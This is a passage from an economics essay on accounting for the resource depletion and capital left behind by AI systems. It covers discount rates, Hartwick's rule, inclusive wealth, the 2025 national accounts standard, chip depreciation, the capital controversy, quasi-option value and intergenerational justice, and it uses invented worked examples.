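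There are several reasons not to read too much into this. Central banks' bond purchases pushed real yields down for years, so a rise since then may have nothing to do with AI. Fear of a severe recession also makes people save more, which keeps safe rates low. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings more of the goods people already buy, saving becomes less attractive. But if it brings new things, such as a cure for dementia, people may save to afford them, and rates might hardly rise.

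Interest rates can also rise without everyone expecting to be richer. In Maresca's model, households compete to accumulate wealth before AI arrives, because wealth will determine their share of the gains. This competition raises one-year rates to between 10 and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. An analyst who discounted the villagers' loss at 10% because rates had risen that high would be assuming that the villagers will get a large share of the gains, when they may have too little wealth to do so.

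Bond prices therefore can't establish how fast AI will make the economy grow. But investors with money at stake don't seem to expect 4.1% growth, so a developer who assumes that rate when discounting losses bears some burden of proof.

### Official rates in 2026

Britain cut its main discount rate for public projects from 3.5% to 3% in 2026. Parashuraman reported the Treasury's announcement for Reuters in September, and the Budget confirmed it, according to the University of York (2026). The old rate came straight from the Ramsey rule, with 0.5% for impatience, 2% for growth with η at 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised η to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5% for the risk of rare economic disasters:

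0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

The reviewers rounded their initial figure up to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, then added one percentage point because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy. They recommended 2.5% for years 31 to 75, 2.25% for years 76 to 125, and a detailed study of well-being instead of a standard rate after that. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so analysts should take the long-term rates from the Treasury's formal response, published with the *Green Book Discount Rate Review 2026* (HM Treasury, 2026), not from the recommendations.

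The United States has no single discount rate. Guidance from 2023 set a default of 2% for judging regulations, but the government withdrew it in February 2025 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). An executive order brought back the 2003 version, which calls for results at both 3% and 7% (EDGI, *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, uses 7% for the office's record of deregulation. For federal water and land projects, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Change in Discount Rate for Water Resources Planning* (2026) set 3.25% for the fiscal year that ended in September. The White House budget office published rates in March for leases and cost-effectiveness studies (OMB, 2026), so those rates don't belong in an account of losses.

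| Rate | $1 million loss in 50 years |
| --- | --- |
| United States, regulations, 2% (withdrawn) | $372,000 |
| United Kingdom, recommended: 3% for 30 years, then 2.5% | $251,000 |
| United States, regulations, lower rate of 3% | $228,000 |
| United States, water and land projects, 3.25% | $202,000 |
| United Kingdom, old rates: 3.5% for 30 years, then 3% | $197,000 |
| United States, regulations, higher rate of 7% | $34,000 |

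The 7% rate is an estimate of what private investment earns before tax. The argument for using it is that someone could invest $34,000 today and have $1 million ready for the villagers who lose their water in 50 years. That works only if somebody sets the money aside, it keeps earning 7%, and the villagers receive it. Without such a fund, discounting at 7% means assuming compensation that the villagers will never get.

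Some losses should be discounted at less than the standard rate because they come when people are least able to bear them. Freeman and Groom recommend starting at 1.5% for projects that protect society in a severe crisis, such as preparation for a pandemic. They intend this as a rare exception, but their reasoning would also apply to an aquifer that a whole region depends on in its worst droughts. Under their lower schedule, the $1 million loss counts as $524,000.

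### Reporting losses by date

An account should show the date and undiscounted value of each loss next to the discounted figure. Freeman and Groom recommend this for projects that affect several generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately. The entries below are invented and use their standard schedule. Each loss is worth $1 million at today's values, and the value of the wetland rises by 1.5% a year, in line with income.

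| Years from now | What people lose | Undiscounted loss | Discounted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Water for a village's gardens | $1 million | $744,000 |
| 50 | Cheap copper for manufacturers | $1 million | $251,000 |
| 50 | A wetland and its fish | $2.1 million | $529,000 |
| 100 | Homes on a flooded coast | $1 million | $78,000 |

The undiscounted column shows that the loss from the flooded homes is as large as the village's, although the last column alone might suggest that it hardly matters. Readers can also apply a different rate to the undiscounted figures. Physical entries, such as litres of water or the number of homes, should stay undiscounted too.

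Every entry with the same date should have the same discount rate, whether it is a gain or a loss. Otherwise a developer could discount its model's future benefits at 2% and the damage at 7%. If one kind of loss deserves special treatment, the analyst should adjust its value, not its discount rate. British guidance used to discount health at 1.5% and most other things at 3.5%. Freeman and Groom point out that letting the value of health rise by 2% a year and discounting it at the ordinary rate gives almost the same result as using the lower rate. Raising the value and also lowering the rate would count the adjustment twice.

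The account must also use the same growth forecast throughout. A developer who assumes 4.1% growth in the discount rate must also assume it when estimating how much more people will value a surviving wetland, and must say which people in the account are likely to share in that growth.

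## Setting the losses against the capital left behind

Later generations will have less copper, gas and groundwater because of an AI system, but they will also have whatever people built with those resources, such as power lines, software and new knowledge. Economists have a well-developed way of comparing the two, which is to treat all of these things as capital and check whether the total has fallen.

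### Deducting depletion like wear on machines

Solow (1992), in *An almost practical step toward sustainability*, compares two countries with the same gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. One wears out half of its machinery that year and the other only a tenth, so the second is clearly doing better for its citizens. National accountants already allow for this by subtracting depreciation. Solow argued that they should also subtract the depletion of natural resources, because a country that has used up its ore likewise has less to produce with next year.

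The correct deduction is the scarcity rent, which is the price minus the cost of extracting the last tonne, rather than the average cost, for each tonne sold. Suppose a country's mines sell a million tonnes of copper at an invented price of $500 a tonne. Extraction costs $300 a tonne on average, but $400 for the last tonne. The mines make a surplus of $200 million, but the rent is only $100 million. Deducting the whole surplus would make the country look poorer than it is.

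Solow then draws on economic theory, which shows that if all prices are right, the corrected net product is the most people can consume this year without forcing anyone to consume less later. It also equals the interest on society's total capital, which includes knowledge. At 5%, capital of $2,000 billion yields $100 billion a year. If people consume $101 billion, they leave capital of $1,999 billion, and sustainable consumption falls to $99.95 billion. Sustaining consumption therefore requires keeping total capital intact.

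### Hartwick's rule

In 1977 the economist John Hartwick showed that a society can keep its consumption constant if it invests all the scarcity rent from its exhaustible resources in produced capital.

The copper example shows why. The country invests its $100 million of rent at 5%, which adds $5 million to next year's output. By Hotelling's rule, the rent also rises by 5%, to $105 a tonne. Next year the mines extract only 960,000 tonnes, and the missing 40,000 tonnes reduce output, after extraction costs, by

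40,000 × $105 = $4.2 million

Output therefore rises by $0.8 million. But the country now has to invest 960,000 × $105 = $100.8 million, which is also $0.8 million more than before. The extra investment takes up all the extra output, so consumption stays the same.

For the general case, let output depend on capital K and resource use R. Let m be the return on one more unit of capital, and p the rent on one more unit of the resource. A dot marks the rate of change over time. Investment equals pR, so

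change in consumption = m × pR + p × Ṙ − (ṗ × R + p × Ṙ) = R × (mp − ṗ)

Hotelling's rule makes ṗ equal to mp, so the result is zero.

The proof assumes a constant population, unchanging technology and correct prices. Capital must also substitute for the resource well enough, which rules out an elasticity of substitution below 1. Even then, the rule guarantees only that consumption won't fall. A poor country that follows it exactly stays poor, and Solow expected such countries to want to invest more. He considered consuming the rents from mining, rather than mining itself, to be the "cardinal sin".

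The analyst can estimate the rent on everything an AI system used and compare it with the value of what the system leaves behind. Whether the mine's owner invested the rent the developer paid is a separate question about the owner's accounts.

### Genuine savings and inclusive wealth

Economists use genuine savings to check whether a whole country is keeping its capital intact. The World Bank calls its version adjusted net savings and calculates it roughly as follows:

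genuine savings = gross saving − depreciation + education spending − depletion − pollution damage

A country that has gross saving of $250 billion and spends $40 billion on education, but loses $150 billion to depreciation, $60 billion to depletion and $30 billion to pollution damage, has genuine savings of $50 billion. A negative figure would mean it was running down its capital.

Inclusive wealth starts from the stocks themselves. Each stock's shadow price is what one more unit would add to present and future well-being, so

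change in inclusive wealth = sum of (shadow price × change in stock)

Analysts hold the prices constant, so that a rise in the price of copper doesn't look like more copper. With invented figures, a data centre's first year might look like this:

| Stock | Change | Shadow price | Change in wealth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow-filling aquifer | −100,000 cubic metres | $3 per cubic metre | −$0.3 million |
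| Carbon dioxide in the air | +10,000 tonnes | −$200 per tonne | −$2.0 million |
| Power line, after depreciation | +$5 million | $1 per dollar | +$5.0 million |
| Newly trained electricians | +50 | $20,000 each | +$1.0 million |
| Total | | | +$3.7 million |

If the data centre pays nothing for the water or the emissions, an account at market prices would show a gain of $6 million. At a shadow price of $600 a tonne for carbon dioxide, it would show a loss of $0.3 million. Solow admitted that shadow prices involve guesswork, but thought careful guesses were better than a price of zero. He expected people to keep relying on physical measurements of the environment as well.

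The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* adds up produced capital, human capital, natural capital and net foreign assets for 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. In the previous edition, Lange, Herrera and Naikal's *Global and Regional Trends in Wealth, 1995–2018* (2021) found that global wealth had grown by 91%, but that wealth per person had stagnated or fallen in 26 countries.

The World Bank mostly uses values close to market prices, while the UN Environment Programme tries to estimate shadow prices. The Programme reports that between 1992 and 2014, produced capital per person roughly doubled and human capital per person rose by about 13%, while natural capital per person fell by nearly 40%. People who believe in weak sustainability can read this as a successful exchange, but those who believe in strong sustainability would want to know which kinds of natural capital were lost.

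### What the 2025 national accounts standard includes

The United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) is the latest international standard for calculating GDP and related figures. The UN Economic and Social Council (2025) recommended in June 2025 that countries use it in their international reporting.

The new standard adopts much of what Solow asked for. Under the 2008 version, statisticians recorded depletion as a change in the size of a stock, which did not affect any measure of income. They now treat it as a cost of production, like wear on a drilling rig. GDP stays the same, but net domestic product (NDP) is now GDP minus depreciation and depletion. In *Volume measures, time series, quarterly estimates and recording natural resources*, the OECD expects statistical offices to publish growth in NDP as well as GDP.

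The definition of depletion is narrow, though. The UN Statistics Division's *Consistency with the 2025 SNA update issues* (2026) quotes the definition as a decrease in a natural resource caused by extracting more than grows back. All extraction of gas and ores therefore counts as depletion, and new discoveries don't offset it. The World Bank, by contrast, counts a commercially useful discovery as an increase in wealth. For wild fish, only the catch beyond natural growth is depletion. Land and renewable energy generally cannot be depleted.

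The OECD's guide to the new standard leaves out water depletion by convention. The UN Statistics Division proposes recording it in physical units in a companion set of environmental accounts, including water from aquifers that don't refill. The OECD explains that permits to emit greenhouse gases are financial assets, not natural resources. So when a data centre runs on gas and pumps groundwater, NDP falls because of the gas used, but not because of the depleted aquifer or the room the data centre's emissions take up in the atmosphere.

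The deduction also appears in the accounts of the country where the extraction happens. When a server in Virginia contains copper mined in Chile, the depletion lowers Chile's NDP, not that of the United States. An analyst accounting for an AI system therefore can't read the depletion it causes from the accounts of the country where it runs.

Early estimates of depletion are rough. *2025 SNA / BPM7* (Tebrake, 2026) presents experimental figures from the International Monetary Fund that use the extractive industries' whole net operating surplus as a stand-in for depletion. Solow warned against this shortcut, which would double the deduction in the copper example.

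The standard also settles how to record AI. The UK Statistics Authority's *SNA Chapters* (2024), a set of late drafts, classes AI systems as computer software and treats data as another produced asset. Both count as capital if their owner uses them in production for more than a year. Statisticians value software that a company makes for itself at an estimated market price, or at cost if they can't estimate one. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, another draft chapter, encourages countries to report AI separately within software. It also records training data separately from the model, since the data could have other uses.

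This treatment can raise GDP much more than NDP. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year, all within one country, on a new model that makes the previous one obsolete. GDP includes that $100 million as investment every year. After a few years, depreciation on the old models also reaches $100 million a year, so the spending adds nothing to NDP. The models' services still count in both figures.

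### How long AI chips last

Companies disagree about how long servers stay useful. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the cost of GPUs and similar hardware over roughly five or six years. Amazon decided that six years was too long for some of its equipment. It also retired some servers and network equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million in the last quarter of 2024, according to company accounts quoted by the finance newsletter Behind the Balance Sheet. Amazon attributed this to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI.

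Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* shows that Meta instead lengthened the useful life of most of its servers to 5.5 years from January 2025, which cut that year's depreciation by $2.92 billion. Calcalist reports that Meta has since extended the life of some non-AI servers to seven years. Most of these figures cover servers in general, so they are weak evidence about AI chips.

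The investment manager Chris Brightman argues in Fortune that AI hardware loses its value much sooner than the companies assume. He contrasts this hardware with steel mills and rail tracks, which companies wrote off over 40 to 45 years. He treats hardware as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers the purchase price, running costs and cost of capital. That is a good way to judge whether buying a chip was wise, but it is too strict for judging whether the chip is still useful. If a chip cost $30,000, brings in $5,000 a year and costs $2,000 a year to run, its owner will keep using it even if it never earns back its price.

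National accountants measure depreciation by the fall in the value of an asset's future benefits, so they can't simply copy company accounts. The difference can be large. Suppose $40 billion of the $150 billion of depreciation in the genuine savings example is for new chips worth $200 billion, with an assumed life of five years. If the chips last only three years, their depreciation rises to $67 billion, and the country's genuine savings fall from $50 billion to $23 billion.

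### Investing $100 million of rent in chips or a power line

The copper-mining country could invest its $100 million of rent in AI chips or in a power line. Suppose each loses the same amount of value every year. Chips that last five years would be worth nothing at the end of that time, while a power line that lasts 40 years would have lost an eighth of its value and still be worth $87.5 million.

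In its drafts, the UK Statistics Authority considers deducting equal amounts each year unsuitable in most circumstances and prefers deducting a constant fraction of the remaining value. The table uses a common convention for that fraction, 2 divided by the asset's life.

| Asset bought for $100 million | Left after 5 years, equal yearly amounts | Left after 5 years, constant fraction | Average depreciation per year of life |
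| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips, 3-year life | $0 | $0.4 million | $33.3 million |
| Chips, 5-year life | $0 | $7.8 million | $20 million |
| Chips, 6-year life | $16.7 million | $13.2 million | $16.7 million |
| Building, 30-year life | $83.3 million | $70.8 million | $3.3 million |
| Power line, 40-year life | $87.5 million | $77.4 million | $2.5 million |

Investing in chips can still satisfy Hartwick's rule. If the owner sets aside $20 million of the chips' revenue each year, there is $100 million to buy new ones when they wear out. The country's capital then stays intact, as it would with the power line. But the owner has to replace the chips every five years, and must not count the $20 million as profit. If AI revenue disappoints and the owner stops replacing them, people in the future inherit worn-out chips.

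The power line could also lose its value if it serves only a remote data centre that later closes. A line that connects a wind farm to a city will be useful for decades.

The analyst also has to consider what investors would have done with the money otherwise. If they would have built the power line, choosing chips and never replacing them leaves later people $87.5 million worse off after five years. If they would have spent the money on holidays, even the chips leave later people better off for as long as they last.

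### Models, data and skills

An AI system leaves several other kinds of capital:

| What remains | What limits its value to later people | Treatment in the national accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Cheaper models that do the same work | Software, often at cost |
| Training data | Going out of date, or a lack of access | Separate asset if used for over a year |
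| Buildings and cooling equipment | Whether anyone else can use them | Buildings and equipment |
| Staff skills | Retirement and changing methods | Not an asset |
| Published algorithms and proofs | Whether people use them, and whether others would have found them anyway | An asset only while the owner benefits |

*Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an OECD paper on the European Union, counts skills as AI investment, along with research, data, equipment and other intellectual property. It uses patents, university courses and workforce statistics to estimate AI's share of ordinary spending in each category. These figures measure spending, which may be very different from what future generations can use.

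Model weights are the hardest of the physical and digital assets to value. The United Nations draft suggests that a long service life may suit AI programs that improve with use. That seems too long for most current models, because cheaper models soon match them even though the weights don't wear out. The analyst should therefore count only the value of the model's lead over its competitors.

### Valuing knowledge that anyone can reuse

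Unlike a chip, a published algorithm doesn't wear out with use, and any number of people can use it at once. Solow counted knowledge as capital that research increases and obsolescence reduces, but added that we know so little about this process that a formal treatment is almost misleading.

National accountants measure knowledge by its value to its owner. According to the UK Statistics Authority's drafts, knowledge is an asset only while it can bring its owner some form of monopoly profit. When an owner gives away copies, statisticians record no transaction with the recipients. They also record nothing when a discovery helps other researchers, unless someone can put a monetary figure on the effect.

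Suppose an AI system finds a scheduling algorithm that could save the world's data centres 100 gigawatt-hours a year. At $50 a megawatt-hour, this is worth $5 million a year. Finding it cost $1 million, and other researchers would have found and published it three years later. At a discount rate of 3%, its value to everyone is

$5 million ÷ 1.03 + $5 million ÷ 1.03² + $5 million ÷ 1.03³ = $14.1 million

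If the developer keeps the algorithm secret and runs a fifth of the data centres that could use it, the benefit is $2.8 million. The national accounts would probably record the algorithm as an asset worth $1 million, which is what it cost. If the developer publishes the algorithm and gains nothing from doing so, the recorded asset can fall to zero while the total benefit rises fivefold, to $14.1 million. An account of what the system leaves behind should therefore use the $14.1 million and state where the three-year figure came from.

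A mathematical proof may have no practical use for decades, or ever. The resources used to produce it are a poor guide to its value, and any forecast of its uses would be made up. The account can still record what the system proved, when, and whether anyone may use the proof, without adding a monetary value to the total.

### Crediting each asset once

The same knowledge can easily appear in several accounts. National accountants have faced this problem with data, and the Eurostat-IMF task team on measuring data assigns a separate value to produced data and excludes that value from the cost of other assets. An analyst can do the same by giving each algorithm or dataset one entry, even if ten models use it.

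Dividing the credit between contributors requires another rule. Suppose two models found the scheduling algorithm together and neither could have found it alone. Both developers could then claim the full $14.1 million. A method named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley avoids this double claim by averaging what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined the work. The first model to join adds nothing and the second adds the whole $14.1 million, so each developer gets $7.05 million. If a human mathematician was also essential, each of the three contributors would get $4.7 million. If either model could have found the algorithm alone, the two developers would still get equal shares, because the first model to join would add everything and the second nothing.

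These shares always add up to the whole, so they suit a sector-wide total, but a consequential account of a single developer still needs its own baseline.

Another kind of double counting is harder to spot. A chip's price already reflects the revenue buyers expect from it, so an account that lists the chip at full value should not also add that revenue. Similarly, if the scheduling algorithm lets a company buy fewer chips, the analyst can count the algorithm's value or the money saved on chips, but not both.

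### When people simply consume the output

Much of what an AI system produces leaves no capital. Businesses mostly use up cloud computing services in making other things, and the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* proposes naming AI computing services in the section on cloud computing. A household that asks a chatbot for tonight's recipe is also consuming the service.

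Other answers leave capital behind. If a hospital uses an AI system to write a scheduling program and runs it for five years, the program is an investment that belongs to the hospital. The AI developer can take credit only for the part of its value that the hospital's programmers would not have produced anyway. If an AI tutor teaches a nurse to read scans, the new skill adds to inclusive wealth, but the national accounts leave it out.

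A meal cooked in 2026 from an AI system's recipe does nothing for a farmer who needs water in 2060, though the household may enjoy it. If a system's output is all consumed, someone has to invest elsewhere to make up for the resources it used. The developer could do this with the money that users pay. If it spends $10 million of that money on a power line, only the line counts as capital left behind, not the answers users paid for.

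## Testing whether total capital is an adequate measure

The data centre in the earlier example drained some groundwater and emitted carbon dioxide, but it also left a power line and newly trained electricians, so total wealth rose by $3.7 million. Its owner could argue that later people have lost no options overall. That argument needs four premises:

1. What people can do in the future depends on the stocks they inherit.
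2. Analysts can add those stocks together at their shadow prices.
3. If the total does not fall, people's options do not shrink.
4. The people who lose options share in the gains.

Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2012), in *Sustainability and the measurement of wealth*, make a careful case for using total capital. They add up the well-being of present and future generations, discounting later years, and prove that a small change raises this sum exactly when it raises total wealth at constant shadow prices. The proof follows almost directly from the definition of a shadow price, but finding those prices and a complete list of stocks is hard.

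### Options that no stock records

When an AI agent books GPUs that it never uses, every capital stock stays the same, but a research group may lose a week of work. A complete account of capital would show that loss, because the group's results would have added to knowledge, but it would miss the loss to a family that goes a week without heating.

Access raises a similar problem. Two villages may sit above identical aquifers and own identical pumps, but in one the law puts households first, and in the other a company holds all the permits. Arrow and colleagues can answer that shadow prices depend on institutions, so the same water is worth less where few people are allowed to use it. They also allow a good with a market price to have a negative shadow price, as when one more boat on an overfished lake leaves the community worse off.

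This answer explains differences between places better than changes over time, because analysts hold shadow prices constant when they compare one year with the next. If a government hands the villagers' permits to a company, the amount of water in the aquifer and its price in the calculation stay the same. To capture such changes, Arrow and colleagues let well-being depend on the date as well as on the stocks, and treat time as an asset. Its value includes the effect of every change that their model doesn't explain, such as new technology or a new water law. They do this because they know of no reliable theory that predicts how institutions develop.

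Solow objected that nobody can choose to have more time. In a follow-up, Arrow, Dasgupta and colleagues (2013) replied that analysts can get the same result by adjusting the other assets for quality. For example, a machine that produces 2% more because of better knowledge counts as 1.02 machines.

The analyst has to measure improvements in knowledge and institutions, usually as the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3%, and extra machines and workers account for 2 percentage points. The analyst attributes the remaining point to these improvements. But if 0.6 points came from pumping more groundwater each year, only 0.4 points are real improvement, and the analyst has counted groundwater depletion as progress. Arrow and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

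Surveys can also track institutions. *Counting What Counts* (2026), by the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, proposes 31 indicators of a country's progress. It measures institutional capital by the proportion of people who have confidence in the civil service, and social capital by the proportion who think most people can be trusted. These figures could show a decline, but nobody has a shadow price for trust. An account of an AI system should therefore list changes in access separately, such as who may draw the water and who may use the trained model.

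### Prices that depend on a forecast

A cubic metre of groundwater may be worth little in 2060 if the region has cheap desalinated water by then, and a great deal if it doesn't. Its shadow price today depends on which of these happens. Arrow and colleagues write that the price depends on "the entire future of the economy", including how well other things will substitute for the stock at each later date. An expected shortage therefore raises the price today, so a capital total can reflect scarcity long before the wells run dry. The disadvantage is that the analyst has to forecast the economy's future before using the total to judge whether that future is in danger.

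Arrow and colleagues criticise the World Bank on similar grounds. In its 2011 estimates, the Bank derived total wealth by assuming that consumption would grow at a constant rate, which assumes much of what the calculation is meant to test. Arrow and colleagues instead value each stock separately and use market prices for machines and buildings. But those prices depend on forecasts too. If buyers of AI chips overestimate revenue, for example, the chips make the country look richer than it is.

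Another economist, Smulders, suggested building an explicit model of the future economy. He pointed out that analysts could then calculate future well-being directly, without shadow prices. Arrow and colleagues replied that models and market prices are both imperfect sources of information, and that using both is better than relying on either alone.

For a single project, the analyst can avoid some of the forecasting by calculating the water price that would change the result. The data centre in the example added $4 million to wealth, not counting the 100,000 cubic metres of groundwater it used. The total therefore stays positive unless the water is worth more than $40 per cubic metre. Readers can then judge whether the water could plausibly become that valuable.

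### The Cambridge capital controversy

A more basic objection is that nobody can measure capital as a single quantity. Joan Robinson, Piero Sraffa and other economists at the University of Cambridge argued this in the 1950s and 1960s against Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow of MIT. Robinson asked how economists could use the quantity of capital to explain the interest rate when a machine's value depends on that rate.

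In 1966 Samuelson conceded an important part of the argument with an example of two ways to make the same product. Method A takes 7 units of labour two periods before the product is ready. Method B takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. If a unit of labour costs 1 and the interest rate per period is r, then

cost of A = 7 × (1 + r)²

cost of B = 2 × (1 + r)³ + 6 × (1 + r)

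| Interest rate per period | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cheaper method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7 | 8 | A |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | B |
| 100% | 28 | 28 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | A |

Method A is cheapest at low interest rates and again at high ones. If each period lasts ten years, the cheapest method changes at about 4.1% and 7.2% a year, so the example doesn't depend on extreme rates. As the rate falls, firms can return to a method they had abandoned. This disproves the general rule, which economists had often assumed, that a falling interest rate leads firms step by step towards methods that use more capital.

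The result undermines formulas that treat all capital as one physical quantity, K. These include the substitution formulas used earlier and a simple model in Arrow and colleagues' reply to Solow. Such formulas can still illustrate an idea, but they do not reliably describe a whole economy.

The controversy does not show that adding up small changes in value is meaningless. To compare a new power line with lost groundwater, an analyst needs to know what each contributes to well-being, not how much capital the country has in some common physical unit. The comparison still depends on the discount rate. Suppose one investment yields $5 million a year for 40 years and another yields $24 million a year for five. At 2%, the first is worth $137 million and the second $113 million. At 7%, the first is worth $67 million and the second $98 million. Replacing the first with the second would therefore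 lower the capital total at 2% and raise it at 7%.

### A steady total can hide a large loss

When Arrow and colleagues applied their method to five countries for the years 1995 to 2000, health was worth more than twice as much as all other capital combined. They valued health by what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. For example, if a million people would each pay $6.30 to reduce that risk by one in a million, together they value preventing one death at $6.3 million, the figure Arrow and colleagues use for the United States. Venezuela passed the sustainability test only because of gains in health.

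Solow and another critic, Hamilton, were alarmed by the size of the health figure. Arrow and colleagues defended it, noting that governments already use such values to set air quality standards. If they are right, a 1% gain in health outweighs a 2% loss of everything else, and a developer whose medical AI lengthened lives slightly could offset the loss of a great many aquifers. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls such a result a "sustainability mirage" and wants to track the limits of the planet's natural systems separately.

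Arrow and colleagues note that a country's wealth may rise for years even when scarce resources or poor substitutes make a later decline unavoidable. Their proof also covers only small changes, so it offers little reassurance about a project that might push an ecosystem past a threshold.

### The value of waiting to learn

Another difficulty is that people may discover what a resource was worth only after they have used it up. Suppose a company wants to cool a data centre with water from an aquifer that will never refill. If it starts pumping now, it gains $8 million in each of two periods. If the water stays in the ground, farmers gain $5 million from it in the first period. In the second, they gain $18 million if the climate turns dry and $2 million if it doesn't, with equal probability. The company could also wait and start pumping in the second period, for a gain of $8 million.

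| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the water now | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Wait, without learning about the climate | 5 | ½ × 18 + ½ × 2 = 10 | 15 |
| Wait and learn | 5 | ½ × 18 + ½ × 8 = 13 | 18 |

Without new information, the best plan after waiting is to leave the water to the farmers, because that gives an average gain of 10, compared with 8 from giving it to the data centre. With new information, the farmers keep the water if the climate turns dry, and the data centre gets it otherwise. This adds 3 to the value of waiting and reverses the choice, because waiting is now better than using the water at once.

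Economists call the extra 3 the quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, as did Claude Henry separately that year. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory. That option value is the overall advantage of waiting and learning over acting at once, which here is 18 − 16 = 2.

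Waiting is better only if the chance of learning something is high enough and the use is irreversible. If research has a probability p of settling the climate question in time, waiting is worth 15 + 3p, which exceeds 16 only if p is above one third. If the aquifer refilled between the periods, the company could pump now and still respond to the new information later, for a total of 8 + 13 = 21, so using the water at once would be best. Renting a GPU for an hour likewise has almost no quasi-option value, because the next customer can use it afterwards.

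In practice, people can usually develop a resource partially. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that some of the standard conclusions change when they can. For instance, pumping a small amount of water might itself show how quickly an aquifer refills.

An analyst who values the aquifer at its average worth will compare 16 with 15 and approve the pumping. A shadow price can include the missing 3, but only if the analyst forecasts both what is likely to happen and what people are likely to learn.

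### Gains in one place and losses in another

Ireland's data centres use about a fifth of the country's metered electricity, according to Aczel and colleagues, and serve customers across Europe. Not all of them run AI, but they show how local the burden can be. If a chatbot runs on Irish electricity, users in Lisbon and Dublin get the same answers, but only the user in Dublin depends on the Irish grid for their own electricity supply. Ireland also gains jobs and tax revenue, though these may not reach the people who pay more for electricity.

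In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar pattern worldwide. They argue that AI's use of materials, water and electricity contributes to unequal exchange between richer and poorer countries, while a few companies in richer countries capture the value. An analyst still has to check who gains and loses in each case, because a poorer country may also receive investment or useful services.

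A global total can hide such transfers. Arrow and colleagues point out that as copper becomes scarcer, countries that own deposits get richer and countries that will have to buy the metal get poorer. The two changes cancel out in the world total.

Even the emissions damage recorded for a country depends on whether the analyst counts the damage it causes or the damage it suffers. Suppose country A emits 90 tonnes of carbon dioxide and country B emits 10. Each tonne costs A $1 and B $4, whichever country emits it.

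| | Damage caused by the country's own emissions | Damage suffered from all emissions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 90 × $5 = $450 | 100 × $1 = $100 |
| Country B | 10 × $5 = $50 | 100 × $4 = $400 |
| World | $500 | $500 |

The World Bank subtracted the damage each country's emissions cause worldwide from that country's wealth. Arrow and colleagues show that a country's own prospects depend on the damage it suffers itself. An account of an AI system needs both kinds of damage, because the developer's responsibility depends on the harm the system's emissions do everywhere, while the people who suffer that harm lose options.

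A capital total can take distribution into account. Dasgupta (2014), in *Measuring the Wealth of Nations*, defines sustainable development as development in which wealth per person, adjusted for its distribution, does not decline. For example, suppose the villagers who lose $0.3 million of groundwater in the data centre example have a tenth of everyone else's income. With the weights that Freeman and Groom propose, a dollar lost by a villager counts about 18 times as much as a dollar lost by anyone else. The villagers' loss then counts as $5.3 million, and the total falls from a gain of $3.7 million to a loss of $1.3 million.

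Weighting makes it harder for a rich group's gains to outweigh a poor group's losses, but not impossible. If the power line were worth $10 million instead of $5 million, the weighted total would be positive again, but the villagers would have no more water. Their options recover only if someone gives them another water supply or something else they can use.

### What Barry and Sen would sustain

Some philosophers would replace total capital with a different aim. In *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*, the political philosopher Brian Barry first rejects the aim of leaving later people equally able to satisfy their wants. They might learn to be content with plastic trees and electronic birds, but he thinks something terrible would have happened to them if they didn't miss the real ones. On this view, a developer can't excuse the loss of a wetland by predicting that people will be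 happy with AI-generated landscapes.

Barry wants us to leave later generations conditions in which they can pursue many different ideas of a good life, rather than choose a way of life for them. Almost all of these ideas require things such as clean water, food, housing, health care and education, and some also require a natural world that people haven't entirely turned over to consumption. Barry holds later generations responsible for their own population growth, so he thinks we owe them equal opportunities only on the assumption that the population will be no larger than it is now. A target for wealth per person would require more of us, because a population that grows by 1% would need 1% more wealth to meet it.

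*Intergenerational Justice of What* (Page, 2007) compares Barry's approach with Amartya Sen's. In earlier work, Barry allowed one generation to use up resources if it compensated the next for lost productive capacity, for example with technology that needs less fuel. Page objects that people with the same resources can have very different lives. If two households each get 100 litres of water a day, that may be too little for the one where somebody needs dialysis at home.

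Sen therefore focuses on capabilities, meaning what people are actually able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving around freely. He wants to preserve, and if possible expand, people's freedoms today without preventing future generations from having "similar, or more, freedoms". His approach comes closest to the definition of a foreclosed option because it is based on what the water lets each person do.

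Capabilities are harder to compare than sums of money, though. If a village loses its gardens but gains electric light in the evenings, its old and new sets of options each include something the other lacks. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoids some of these comparisons by listing ten central capabilities and asking whether anyone falls below a minimum level of any of them. People without safe drinking water therefore have an urgent claim. But Page points out that her list gives play the same weight as life. It also offers no way to choose between losses that leave everyone above the minimum.

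### A dashboard in place of one number

In 2009 a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi recommended shifting the emphasis from economic production to well-being and sustainability. A successor group, whose recommendations the OECD published, concluded that no single measure can show how well a country is doing. It wanted policymakers to use a dashboard, a small set of indicators covering living conditions, inequality and sustainability.

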